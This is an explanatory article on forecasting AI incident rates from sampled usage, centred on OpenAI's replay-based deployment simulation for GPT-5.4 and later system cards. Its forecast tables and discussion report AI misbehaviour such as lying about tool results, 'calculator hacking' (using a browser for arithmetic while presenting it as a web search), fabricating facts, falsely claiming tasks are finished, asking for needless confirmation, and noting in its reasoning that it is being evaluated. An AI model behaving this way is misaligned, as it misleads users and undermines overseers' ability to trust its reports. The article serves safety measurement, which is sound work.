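# Forecasting incident rates of deployed AI systems from sampled usage data

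## Incidents, exposure and what a sample can show

Forecasting incident rates from sampled usage data means examining a small part of an AI system's use to predict how often the system will misbehave or cause harm. Developers want these forecasts before they release a model, and regulators and outside researchers want them to check developers' claims. A popular chatbot produces far more conversations than any team could review, and privacy and commercial secrecy restrict access to most of them anyway. Forecasters therefore start from a sample, such as some of last month's conversations or a public archive of chats.

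Reliability engineers and epidemiologists have used the underlying statistics for decades, but they have only recently been applied to language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast the rates of twenty kinds of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and compared them with the rates observed in real conversations. Such a comparison is meaningful only if both rates count the same events over the same kind of use, which is hard to arrange.

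### Incidents and misbehaviour

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes or contributes to harm. Misbehaviour is an output or action that breaks a stated rule for the system. Either can occur without the other. For example, OpenAI tracks a misbehaviour called "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a web search. This misleads the user about where the answer came from, but in most cases, presumably, nothing worse happens. A system can also contribute to harm with a reply that no rule forbids.

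Studies of sampled conversations mostly count misbehaviour, because logs contain the system's replies but not their consequences. Estimating an incident rate also requires the share of misbehaviour that leads to harm, which analysts seldom know.

The word "incident" has no settled meaning either. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared existing definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The OECD's definition covers events that lead directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also requires that harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, includes near misses as well. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, includes certain cases of a model deceiving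 its own developer even when nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Incident counts from the same month of logs will therefore differ depending on the definition used, perhaps by a lot.

Sidhu and colleagues also list as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a model gives the same dangerous answer to 5,000 people, an engineer looking for causes may reasonably record one fault. Calculating a rate requires counting all 5,000, because the numerator must count occasions, as the denominator does.

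### Why a count needs a denominator

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, measured in turns, conversations, users, tasks or miles. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. It needs a unit, as in 10 incidents per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply by the model.

An incident count is almost impossible to interpret without a measure of exposure. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count mixes how readily people notice and report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. A count could double because any of these changed, or because news coverage increased. Their remedy begins with a question that names the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the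 period, such as "Among these subjects with this opportunity, how many such events occur per year?"

Their worked example concerns American users who turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, so the count measures misbehaviour more than injury. They estimate about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a 1.7-fold increase. Over the same two years, the number of conversations in which this could have happened tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. The rate therefore fell from 60 to about 33 per 100 conversations, even though the count rose.

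I̶t would be a mistake to quote those two rates as measurements.

The analysts took the share of bad replies (60% until July 2025, 8% by the last quarter) from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), which reports those results, warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic. The analysts also applied ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. When they included their own uncertainty in the calculation, "more use, less harm per use" received a weight of 59% and "both rising" received 10%, while the remaining 32% had no clear classification. A fall in the rate is therefore the likelier reading but far from certain, and the point about denominators holds whether or not the rate fell.

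### Present rates, future rates and unknown failures

Forecasting an incident rate is harder than estimating the present one. To estimate the present rate, an analyst samples current use, counts the failures and accounts for chance variation. A forecast concerns future use, often of a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. The users, the model and the surrounding software can all change in the meantime, and extra sampling can't remove the error those changes cause.

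Discovering an unknown kind of failure is a separate task, because nobody has defined the failure yet and so its occurrences can't be counted. A person or a program has to notice the odd behaviour among hundreds of thousands of ordinary replies. Williams and colleagues finish this step before they measure any rates. They audit a candidate model's replies for misbehaviour that is not on their list, add what they find, and finalise the grading instructions for every category.

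### The unit changes the number

OpenAI's October 2025 post is a clear example because it reports the same three concerns both by user and by message. The values in the last column come from simple division.

| Conversations with signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
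| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) multiplied the user figure by more than 800 million weekly users and correctly arrived at over a million people a week. "One message in 2,000" would describe much the same traffic but leave a very different impression. Both numbers describe what users wrote, so they measure exposure, the occasions on which a bad reply could do serious damage, and not the rate of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% this way to build their denominator.

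In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit indicators, while the message figure also includes implicit ones, so the ratio of 3 reflects a change of definition as well as unit. OpenAI also cautions that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably.

Could one convert between the columns? Only with knowledge of how the messages cluster. Let $p$ be the share of messages with the sign, $M$ the average number of messages per active user in a week, $u$ the share of users with at least one such message, and $k$ the average number of such messages among those users. Counting the flagged messages per active user in two ways gives

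$$pM = uk, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{pM}{k}.$$

OpenAI's post gives $p$ and $u$ (roughly, because of the complication noted earlier) but not $M$ or $k$. If $M$ were 30, a value chosen only for illustration, $k$ would be $0.0005 \times 30 / 0.0015 = 10$, meaning each affected user sent ten such messages in the week. If the same messages had been spread randomly across all users, a user's chance of sending at least one would have been $1-(1-0.0005)^{30}$, or about 1.5%, ten times the share OpenAI reported.

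The same applies to misbehaviour by the model. At 10 failures per 100,000 turns, a person who has 1,000 turns in a year has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one failure, if failures are independent. If failures instead come in runs of twenty within a single conversation, only about 0.5% of such people will see any, but those who do will typically see twenty. The per-turn rate is the same in both cases, so estimating how many people are affected requires sampling users, or at least recording which user each turn belongs to.

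### Sampling error

The usual model treats each sampled item as a trial that fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of failures $K$ in $N$ trials then follows a binomial distribution. The natural estimate of the rate is $K/N$, and its standard error is close to $\sqrt{K}/N$ when failures are rare. Precision therefore depends far more on the number of failures than on the size of the sample. Ten failures in 100,000 turns give an estimate of 10 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 3.2 per 100,000.

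A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 3.8 to 16.2 per 100,000. An exact calculation gives 4.8 to 18.4, which extends further above the estimate than below it because a rate cannot be negative. The textbook method gives an impossible negative lower limit when the sample contains a single failure, and its interval shrinks to a point at zero when there are none, even though a clean sample cannot prove that the failure never happens.

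The width of the interval also depends on whether the turns are independent. Suppose the 100,000 turns come from 10,000 conversations of ten turns each, and all the turns in a conversation fail or succeed together. The sample then holds only 10,000 independent trials, and any interval calculated from 100,000 will be too narrow.

### The rule of three

A clean sample does carry information. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failure in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample:

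$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 conversations with no incident, the upper 95% bound is 3 per 100,000. At that bound, a service that handles 100 million conversations a week would have 3,000 incidents a week. In the clustered example, where 100,000 turns amount to 10,000 trials, the bound rises to 30 per 100,000.

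The bound is a poor forecast because the true rate may lie anywhere below it. Zero is also a poor forecast, because a single later incident would make it wrong by an infinite factor. Williams and colleagues instead use $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, which predicts about 0.5 incidents per 100,000 after a sample of 100,000 with no incidents. Someone who checks twenty categories needs a higher bound for each, because the twenty 5% risks of error add up. Dividing the 5% by twenty raises the bound from $3/N$ to about $6/N$.

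Ruling out kinds of failure that nobody has yet identified takes still more data. Williams and colleagues claimed that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate, assuming that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten such kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them, at or above the threshold rate, would appear fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 sampled items, the threshold was 2.86 per 100,000, or twenty expected appearances. The rule of three would have given 0.43 per 100,000 for a failure that the analyst already knew how to recognise. The assumption about the audit is generous, because ten unusual replies among 700,000 are easy to miss, and the only direct evidence of the audit's sensitivity is one behaviour that, in retrospect, it would have caught.

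OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, for known behaviours, the lowest rate its experiments could practically measure was about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of one million.

### Failure-free miles

Self-driving cars met this arithmetic first. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013 the human rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With each mile as a trial, reliability $R$ (the chance of completing a mile without a death) and confidence $C$, the required distance is

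$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, that record could not exclude a fatality rate about 200 times that of human drivers.

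The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because a single death would raise it to about 435 million under the same model. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would need only 3.9 million miles without one. Analysts of AI systems have the same incentive to count frequent misbehaviour instead of rare harm, but as with cars, a good record on the frequent event does not establish the rate of the rare one.

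Critics have disputed the details. The blog Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent trials. It gets 291 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million, although part of the difference seems to come from a larger national mileage in its denominator. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper from SAE International, objects that RAND's model and two others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. The textbook interval does have this problem, but the 275 million figure does not use that interval, and both billion-mile figures assume nearly 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to be tolerable. The objection applies more strongly to anyone who reports a symmetrical margin of error after seeing only two or three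 failures.

The benchmark is a more awkward problem because the human rate changes over time and is measured imperfectly. Human drivers' fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a self-driving car could match the 1994 rate and still be less safe than human drivers in 2013. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries go unreported. Including those would raise the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles.

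### When a sample supports a forecast

To forecast an incident rate from a sample, the analyst must know how each conversation came to be in it. A uniform draw gives an equal chance only to the turns it could reach, so Williams and colleagues describe their rates as most representative of the filtered ChatGPT traffic they drew from. The labels must also be accurate, which is hard when failures are rare. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Finally, there must be enough data to estimate the rate in question, and later use must resemble the sampled use. A million turns will reduce the chance error in last month's rate, but they don't account for a new tool or a world event that changes what people ask for, so Williams and colleagues treat their forecasts as conditional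 on the traffic they sampled.

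## Forecasting a new model's rates by replaying recent conversations

Before release, a new model has no usage logs to sample, but its developer has logs from the model it will replace, which contain users' requests and the conversation before each one. Deployment simulation, the method behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts, takes conversations from those logs, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. If people keep making similar requests, the share of bad replies in the replay should be close to the share after release.

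Williams and colleagues cite an earlier use of the idea in a 2013 paper on computational advertising by Léon Bottou and others, which treated a change to a running system as a counterfactual where the past is fixed and only the algorithm differs. OpenAI's version grew out of what three members of the Williams team called "production evaluations" in a December 2025 blog post, and the June 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of that post's misalignment categories. OpenAI also checked GPT-5.2 for deception on representative ChatGPT prompts, and it estimated rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.4 in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) credits the company's earlier research only with predicting whether a model's true rates would rise very significantly, which is easier than predicting the rates themselves.

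### One new reply per conversation

The procedure has five steps.

1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Each draw yields a conversation prefix, meaning the conversation up to and including that message.
2. The candidate model writes one reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles production as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
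4. The developer adds any new kinds of interest, freezes the grading instructions for every category, and counts. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, the developer samples real conversations with the new model and runs the same frozen graders on them. That share is the realised rate.

In symbols, let $Y$ be the current model, $X$ the candidate and $D_Y$ the distribution of prefixes from $Y$'s use. The forecast for category $c$ is

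$$r_c(X \to Y) = \Pr_{h \sim D_Y}\left[\text{the grader for } c \text{ flags } X\text{'s reply to } h\right],$$

and the hope is that it lies close to $r_c(X)$, the rate once people are using $X$.

Sampling messages instead of whole conversations gives a long conversation more chances to enter the sample, which suits a rate measured per assistant turn. Freezing the graders keeps the comparison fair, because a developer who could rewrite the grading instructions after release could make almost any forecast match almost any outcome.

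The candidate model writes only one reply in each conversation. All earlier turns, including the assistant's, come from the original conversation with the old model, so replay misses misbehaviour that would build up over many turns with the new model. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

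Replay appeals to OpenAI largely for practical reasons. A developer with a working replay pipeline can look for a wider range of failures by simulating more traffic, without needing someone to anticipate each failure and write test prompts by hand. The prompts also give the candidate model few cues that it is being tested, because real users wrote them.

### The GPT-5.4 experiment

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They used only the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 supplied the first set of prefixes and had no predecessor in the data, so the four releases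 give three forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, and only the GPT-5.4 forecast tests the method on outcomes the forecasters had not seen.

Eleven of the twenty categories concern content such as harassment, extremism or encouragement of emotional dependence. Eight are forms of deception or poor conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The last is the model remarking in its reasoning that it is being evaluated, which is more a warning sign for testers than a misbehaviour. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading and labelled only the last reply in each conversation. Since the forecast and the realised rate both depend on this grader, a close match between them does not show that its labels were right.

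The team first registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026 with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans. After the release, it made the replay more realistic, which changed the forecasts, and it registered the new figures on 20 April. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The outcomes came from 12 to 26 March, a window the team had defined in advance as days 7 to 21 after release. These dates imply a release on 5 March, one day before the first registration, although the paper describes that registration as preceding the release. The discrepancy matters little because the measurement window had not yet opened on either date.

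Williams and colleagues call the April forecasts "outcome-blinded", meaning that the forecasters froze their numbers before seeing the measured rates and so could not adjust the replay to match them. But they made these forecasts after release, too late to inform the decision to release the model. By 20 April people had been using GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks, long enough for complaints and colleagues' impressions to reach the team. Readers also have to take the blinding on trust, because the registry can show when the team filed its forecasts but not whether it had already seen the outcome data, which the same company held. In its June announcement, OpenAI called the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered without mentioning the April revision.

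The April update kept the categories, measurement window, hypotheses and scoring rule from March. This is reassuring, because changing any of them would have given the team far more room to improve its result than improving the replay did.

### Scoring a forecast

For most of their descriptions, Williams and colleagues use multiplicative error. With forecast $p$ and realised rate $\theta$, it is

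$$\max\left(\frac{p}{\theta}, \frac{\theta}{p}\right).$$

If the realised rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 per 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of two. Measuring error as a ratio fits how a safety team might think about rare events, since twice as many dangerous replies is serious at any starting level, even if the absolute difference looks tiny.

The ratio is unusable when either rate is zero, so the team estimates both forecast and realised rates as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, an adjustment known as Jeffreys smoothing. This is the mean of the posterior distribution under a standard prior for proportions, the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half. The adjustment hardly affects a category with hundreds of occurrences, but it can create differences between samples that have none. For example, samples of 100,000 and 700,000 turns with no failures get rates of 0.5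 and 0.07 per 100,000, an apparent gap of 7×.

The registered tests use a different score, the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real turns, a forecast of $p$ receives

$$\mathrm{NLL}(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

The score measures how surprising the observed count would be to someone who believed the forecast, so lower is better. The true rate has the best expected score, so forecasters have no reason to report a higher or lower rate than they believe.

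For rare events, the amount by which a forecast falls short of a perfect one is very nearly

$$\theta \ln\frac{\theta}{p} - \theta + p,$$

and this expression explains much of what follows. For a given multiplicative error, the penalty grows in proportion to the realised rate. Missing by 2× on a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 turns costs a hundred times as much as missing by 2× on one that occurs three times, even if the rarer behaviour is far more dangerous. The penalty is also lopsided. Forecasting twice the true rate costs about 60% more than forecasting half of it, which is the reverse of what most safety teams would choose.

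### Does it beat assuming that nothing changes?

Without running a simulation, a developer could predict that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The team registered this "previous-rate" forecast as its main comparison. The table gives rates per 100,000 assistant turns for seven of the twenty categories. The two error columns come from dividing the published rates.

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realised rate | Error of forecast | Error of previous rate |
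|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |

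The method's best forecast was for lying about tools, which covers replies that misstate what a tool returned or invent a result that no tool produced. GPT-5.2 did this 65 times per 100,000 turns. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198, about three times as high, and the realised rate was 207. In log-likelihood terms, the replay forecast fell short of a perfect forecast by about 0.2 per 100,000 turns, while a forecast equal to GPT-5.2's rate fell short by about 97.

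The simulation did worse than the previous rate at forecasting fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true after indicating in its own reasoning that it is not. GPT-5.2's rate was 268 per 100,000 turns. The simulation predicted that the new model's rate would fall to 127, but it rose to 322. The simulation's penalty was about 105 per 100,000 turns, compared with about 5 for the previous rate, and this difference cancelled everything the simulation had gained by better forecasting lying about tools.

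The simulation scored better than the previous rates in 11 of the twenty categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the registered test gave $p = 0.66$. That test recalculates the result for every combination of plus and minus signs on the twenty score differences, about a million in all. If the two methods were equally good, every combination would be equally likely. In roughly two-thirds of the combinations, the simulation does at least as well against the previous rates as it did in the real data, so the experiment provides no evidence that the simulation is better overall.

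The answer was no at every stage of the analysis. The differences in the next table are in log-likelihood per 100,000 turns, and a negative difference favours the simulation.

| Version | Simulation better in | Mean difference in score | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| Revised forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 |
| April forecasts, inputs corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |

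The last change came from a transcription error. The registered baseline listed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a poor predictor. Correcting it accounts for the entire shift from −7.8 to +3.2. Williams and colleagues disclose the error and base their conclusions only on the corrected analysis, although the correction makes their method look worse. The shift also shows how much a single category can change the average. Three categories (fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking) make up about four-fifths of the total absolute difference in score, so the test rests on much less evidence than twenty categories would suggest. It could easily have missed a real but moderate advantage.

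The registered test is therefore a weak basis for rejecting the method. The team attributes the poor average to many of GPT-5.4's rates being close to GPT-5.2's, so that the previous rate was already a good forecast, while the replay adds some error of its own, mostly because it does not reproduce the production environment exactly. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the previous rate in eight of the eleven categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed by less. On this reading, the method works for large changes, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

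A weakness of this defence is that the 1.5× cut uses the realised rates, which nobody has before release. It also selects only categories in which the previous rate is, by definition, wrong by at least 1.5×. A developer would have to apply the cut to the forecasts instead. Eight of the twenty GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from the previous rate by 1.5× or more. The simulation came closer to the realised rate than the previous rate did in four of these categories: lying about tools, needless confirmation, remarks about being evaluated and violent wrongdoing. The previous rate was closer for fabricated facts, calculator hacking, harassment and claims of real-world experience. Eight categories from one release are too few to be conclusive, but they give little reason to act on a large forecast change without further checks.

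Predictions of whether a rate will rise or fall look better. Williams and colleagues make them by comparing the new model's simulated rate with a simulated rate for the old model, so distortions common to both replays tend to cancel. Across the three forecasts, they predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5×. They were correct in 20 of 27 cases, including small changes, for the nine content categories that also have an evaluation on deliberately difficult prompts. Both results combine the blinded forecast with the retrospective ones.

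### What a correlation of 0.91 means

The most favourable summary of the experiment is a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and realised rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-release pairs. OpenAI also reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5×. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

Both figures are accurate, but they measure performance on a fairly easy task. The categories range from about two occurrences per 100,000 turns to more than 300, and their order changes slowly from one model to the next. Anyone who knows that concealed uncertainty is common and extremist content is rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rates. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

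The two methods differ more in their large errors. The simulation missed by more than 2× in five categories, compared with seven for the previous rates, but its worst miss was 21×, compared with 5×. All five of the simulation's large misses were underestimates: calculator hacking, extremism, emotional reliance, fabricated facts and claims of real-world experience. In a safety forecast, underestimating a rate is more dangerous than overestimating it by the same factor, and neither the correlation nor the multiplicative error shows whether a forecast was too low or too high. Williams and colleagues accept that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the pipeline in its current form.

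### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast covers only the categories on the list. The audit in step 3 is meant to find more categories to add, and it is useful even without a rate estimate, because a single clear example can be enough to alert a developer.

The team also registered its claim that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at or above about 2.9 per 100,000 turns. To test it, they ran the audit on the real conversations after release. Had it turned up a candidate, a separate adjudication would have decided whether an existing category already covered it. For a truly new kind, the team would then have written a grader and counted every occurrence in the sample. The threshold $\theta^\ast$ is the lowest rate that satisfies

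$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta^\ast) < 10\right] \le \frac{0.05}{10},$$

with the ten occurrences on the left and the ten permitted kinds on the right. The audit found no new kind, as the team had predicted.

This result depends on the assumption that the audit notices every pattern that occurs at least ten times in the sample. If the audit needed 30 occurrences to notice a pattern reliably, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 6.6 per 100,000. If it needed 100, the threshold would be about 18 per 100,000, which is higher than the realised rates of ten of the twenty known categories. The study does not measure how many occurrences the audit needs. An experiment could test this by planting known examples of an unlisted misbehaviour in the sample and checking how many the audit finds.

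The evidence that the audit works comes from calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. It is the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. When they simulated GPT-5.1's deployment after the fact and audited the replies, the audit found it. If OpenAI had run the same procedure before releasing GPT-5.1, it would presumably have had a chance to fix the problem first. The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. They also already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, which made it easier to find than it would have been before the release.

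Poor realism in the replay weakens the search for new failures as well as the estimates for known ones. In the GPT-5.4 forecast, the replay produced calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 turns, while real use produced it at 35.2. If a new behaviour had been suppressed to the same degree, a simulation of 200,000 turns would have contained three or four examples instead of about seventy, too few for even the optimistic assumption about the audit to apply.

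### Forecasts in later system cards

The method's value as a public check depends on developers publishing their forecasts and later comparing them with the rates observed after release. OpenAI has published forecasts for ordinary chat traffic in at least two system cards since GPT-5.4.

OpenAI published the first such forecast with GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. By replaying GPT-5.4 conversations, it estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 turns would count as potential harassment under its policy. It described the pipeline as experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases, which were visible when it replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself and got different rates from the real ones. It also forecast that some kinds of deception would become more common and others less. It suspected that the apparent rise in fabricated facts came partly from removing personal details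 from the conversations, which can make a truthful reply look invented.

These forecasts cover the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards around it in ChatGPT, so OpenAI expected real rates to be lower. Anyone checking the forecasts later would need to grade the model's raw replies, because grading what users finally saw would make the model look better than it was.

OpenAI did not publish that check in its next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released on 9 July. The company explains there that it had changed the simulation pipeline so much that GPT-5.5's production rates were no longer comparable with the April estimates. It judged a fair validation infeasible and promised to prioritise one for future cards. The reason is plausible for a method under development, but the first chat forecasts published after the GPT-5.4 experiment still went unscored in the card where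 readers would have looked for the score.

The July card gives new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together, made by replaying GPT-5.5 conversations. OpenAI expected about the same overall amount of disallowed content as with GPT-5.5. Changes in two categories were statistically significant. Sexual content rose from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 turns, and harmful replies on mental health fell from about 30 to 20. Among the forms of misalignment, concealed uncertainty fell by 10% and false claims of having finished a task fell by about 30%. The replay contained no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of tests, so across ten categories with no real change, chance alone would produce up to one "significant" result on average.

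The card compares the simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulated GPT-5.5 instead of setting it against GPT-5.5's real rates. If the replay understates a category by the same factor for both models, that factor drops out of the comparison. Multiplying the old model's real rate by the simulated change then gives a corrected forecast:

$$\hat r_c(X) = r_c(Y) \times \frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(Y \to Y)}.$$

The GPT-5.4 data allow a rough test of this correction. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 and its real rate was 56.0. The correction raises GPT-5.4's forecast from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the realised rate of 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, it makes the forecast worse, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.1 when the realised rate was 11.4. Across the nine content categories with the necessary figures, the correction reduces the typical error only from about 1.5× to 1.4×.

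To check the pipeline, OpenAI again replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error against real rates was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment. Chance could explain most of the disallowed-content errors, but several of the misalignment errors were too large for that. This check measures how closely the replay reproduces the behavior of a model already in use. A good forecast requires a close match, but the check doesn't account for changes in what people ask after a new model's release.

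Readers can't treat the figures from successive cards as a trend. In April OpenAI forecast 56 harassing replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, and in July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when it simulated both models with the July pipeline, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement presumably came from the change in measurement. The mental health figure rose, from a realised 5 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 to a simulated 30 for GPT-5.5. A developer could avoid this problem by running the old graders alongside the new ones for one release.

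The replay forecasts in the model-safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) cover coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees. Those sections contain no forecast for ordinary chat traffic and do not compare the July forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol with the rates that followed.

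## How later use differs from the sampled use

A replay measures a new model's failure rate on past conversations, which can differ from the rate in later use that we want to forecast. There are four reasons for this: the sample leaves out some use, people's requests change over time, the replay doesn't exactly reproduce the real product, and users or attackers respond to the new model. Some of these differences bias the forecast in a fairly predictable direction, usually downward, while others could bias it either way.

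### Traffic left out of the sample

The filter described earlier removed conversations with attachments, Temporary Chats (which don't appear in a user's chat history) and conversations from users who opt out of sharing their data. It also removed use of ChatGPT Enterprise and of the API, through which developers build OpenAI's models into their products. Williams and colleagues also left out use by OpenAI employees and all use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

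They applied the same filter to the conversations they used to check the forecasts, so a close match between forecast and outcome cannot reveal any bias from the exclusions. To see why, let $w$ be the share of use that the filter removes, $r_{\text{in}}$ the misbehaviour rate in the use that remains and $r_{\text{out}}$ the rate in the use it removes. The rate over all use is

$$r_{\text{all}} = (1-w)\,r_{\text{in}} + w\,r_{\text{out}}.$$

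The check compares a forecast of $r_{\text{in}}$ with a measurement of $r_{\text{in}}$, without using $r_{\text{out}}$. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter removed 40% of use. If that 40% contained no failures, $r_{\text{in}}$ would overstate the overall rate by a factor of 1.7. If failures were five times as common there as in the rest, $r_{\text{in}}$ would understate the overall rate by a factor of 2.6, and a higher $r_{\text{out}}$ would make the understatement larger. So $r_{\text{in}}$ can overstate the overall rate only modestly, but there is hardly any limit on how far it can understate it.

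The likely direction of the bias depends on the kind of use. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for subjects they least want on record, in which case the sample understates failures in conversations about self-harm or sex. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, raise a similar concern about chats that people volunteered for a public archive. Company accounts probably contain less abuse than personal ones, so leaving them out would overstate the rate of harassment across all use. For attachments and the API, the direction is unclear. A model might invent facts about an uploaded contract more often than it does in ordinary chat, or less often because it can refer to the text.

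OpenAI could remove some of these gaps. Attachments were excluded because of a technical limitation, and OpenAI could measure the difference directly with a pipeline that handled files. The gap left by users who refuse to share their data is harder to close, because sampling their conversations would defeat the purpose of refusing.

For its replays of coding work with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI sampled only employees' Codex tasks that used at least one tool and whose conversation and workspace it could reconstruct. Tasks that depend heavily on outside systems are presumably harder to reconstruct, and they also give an agent the chance to delete someone's cloud data or misuse a password. This selection therefore probably lowers the estimated rate of severe actions. Employees may also give an agent more access to internal systems than customers do, but few are trying to misuse the agent. OpenAI treats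 the results as a signal about internal risk and not as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

### Changes in use over time

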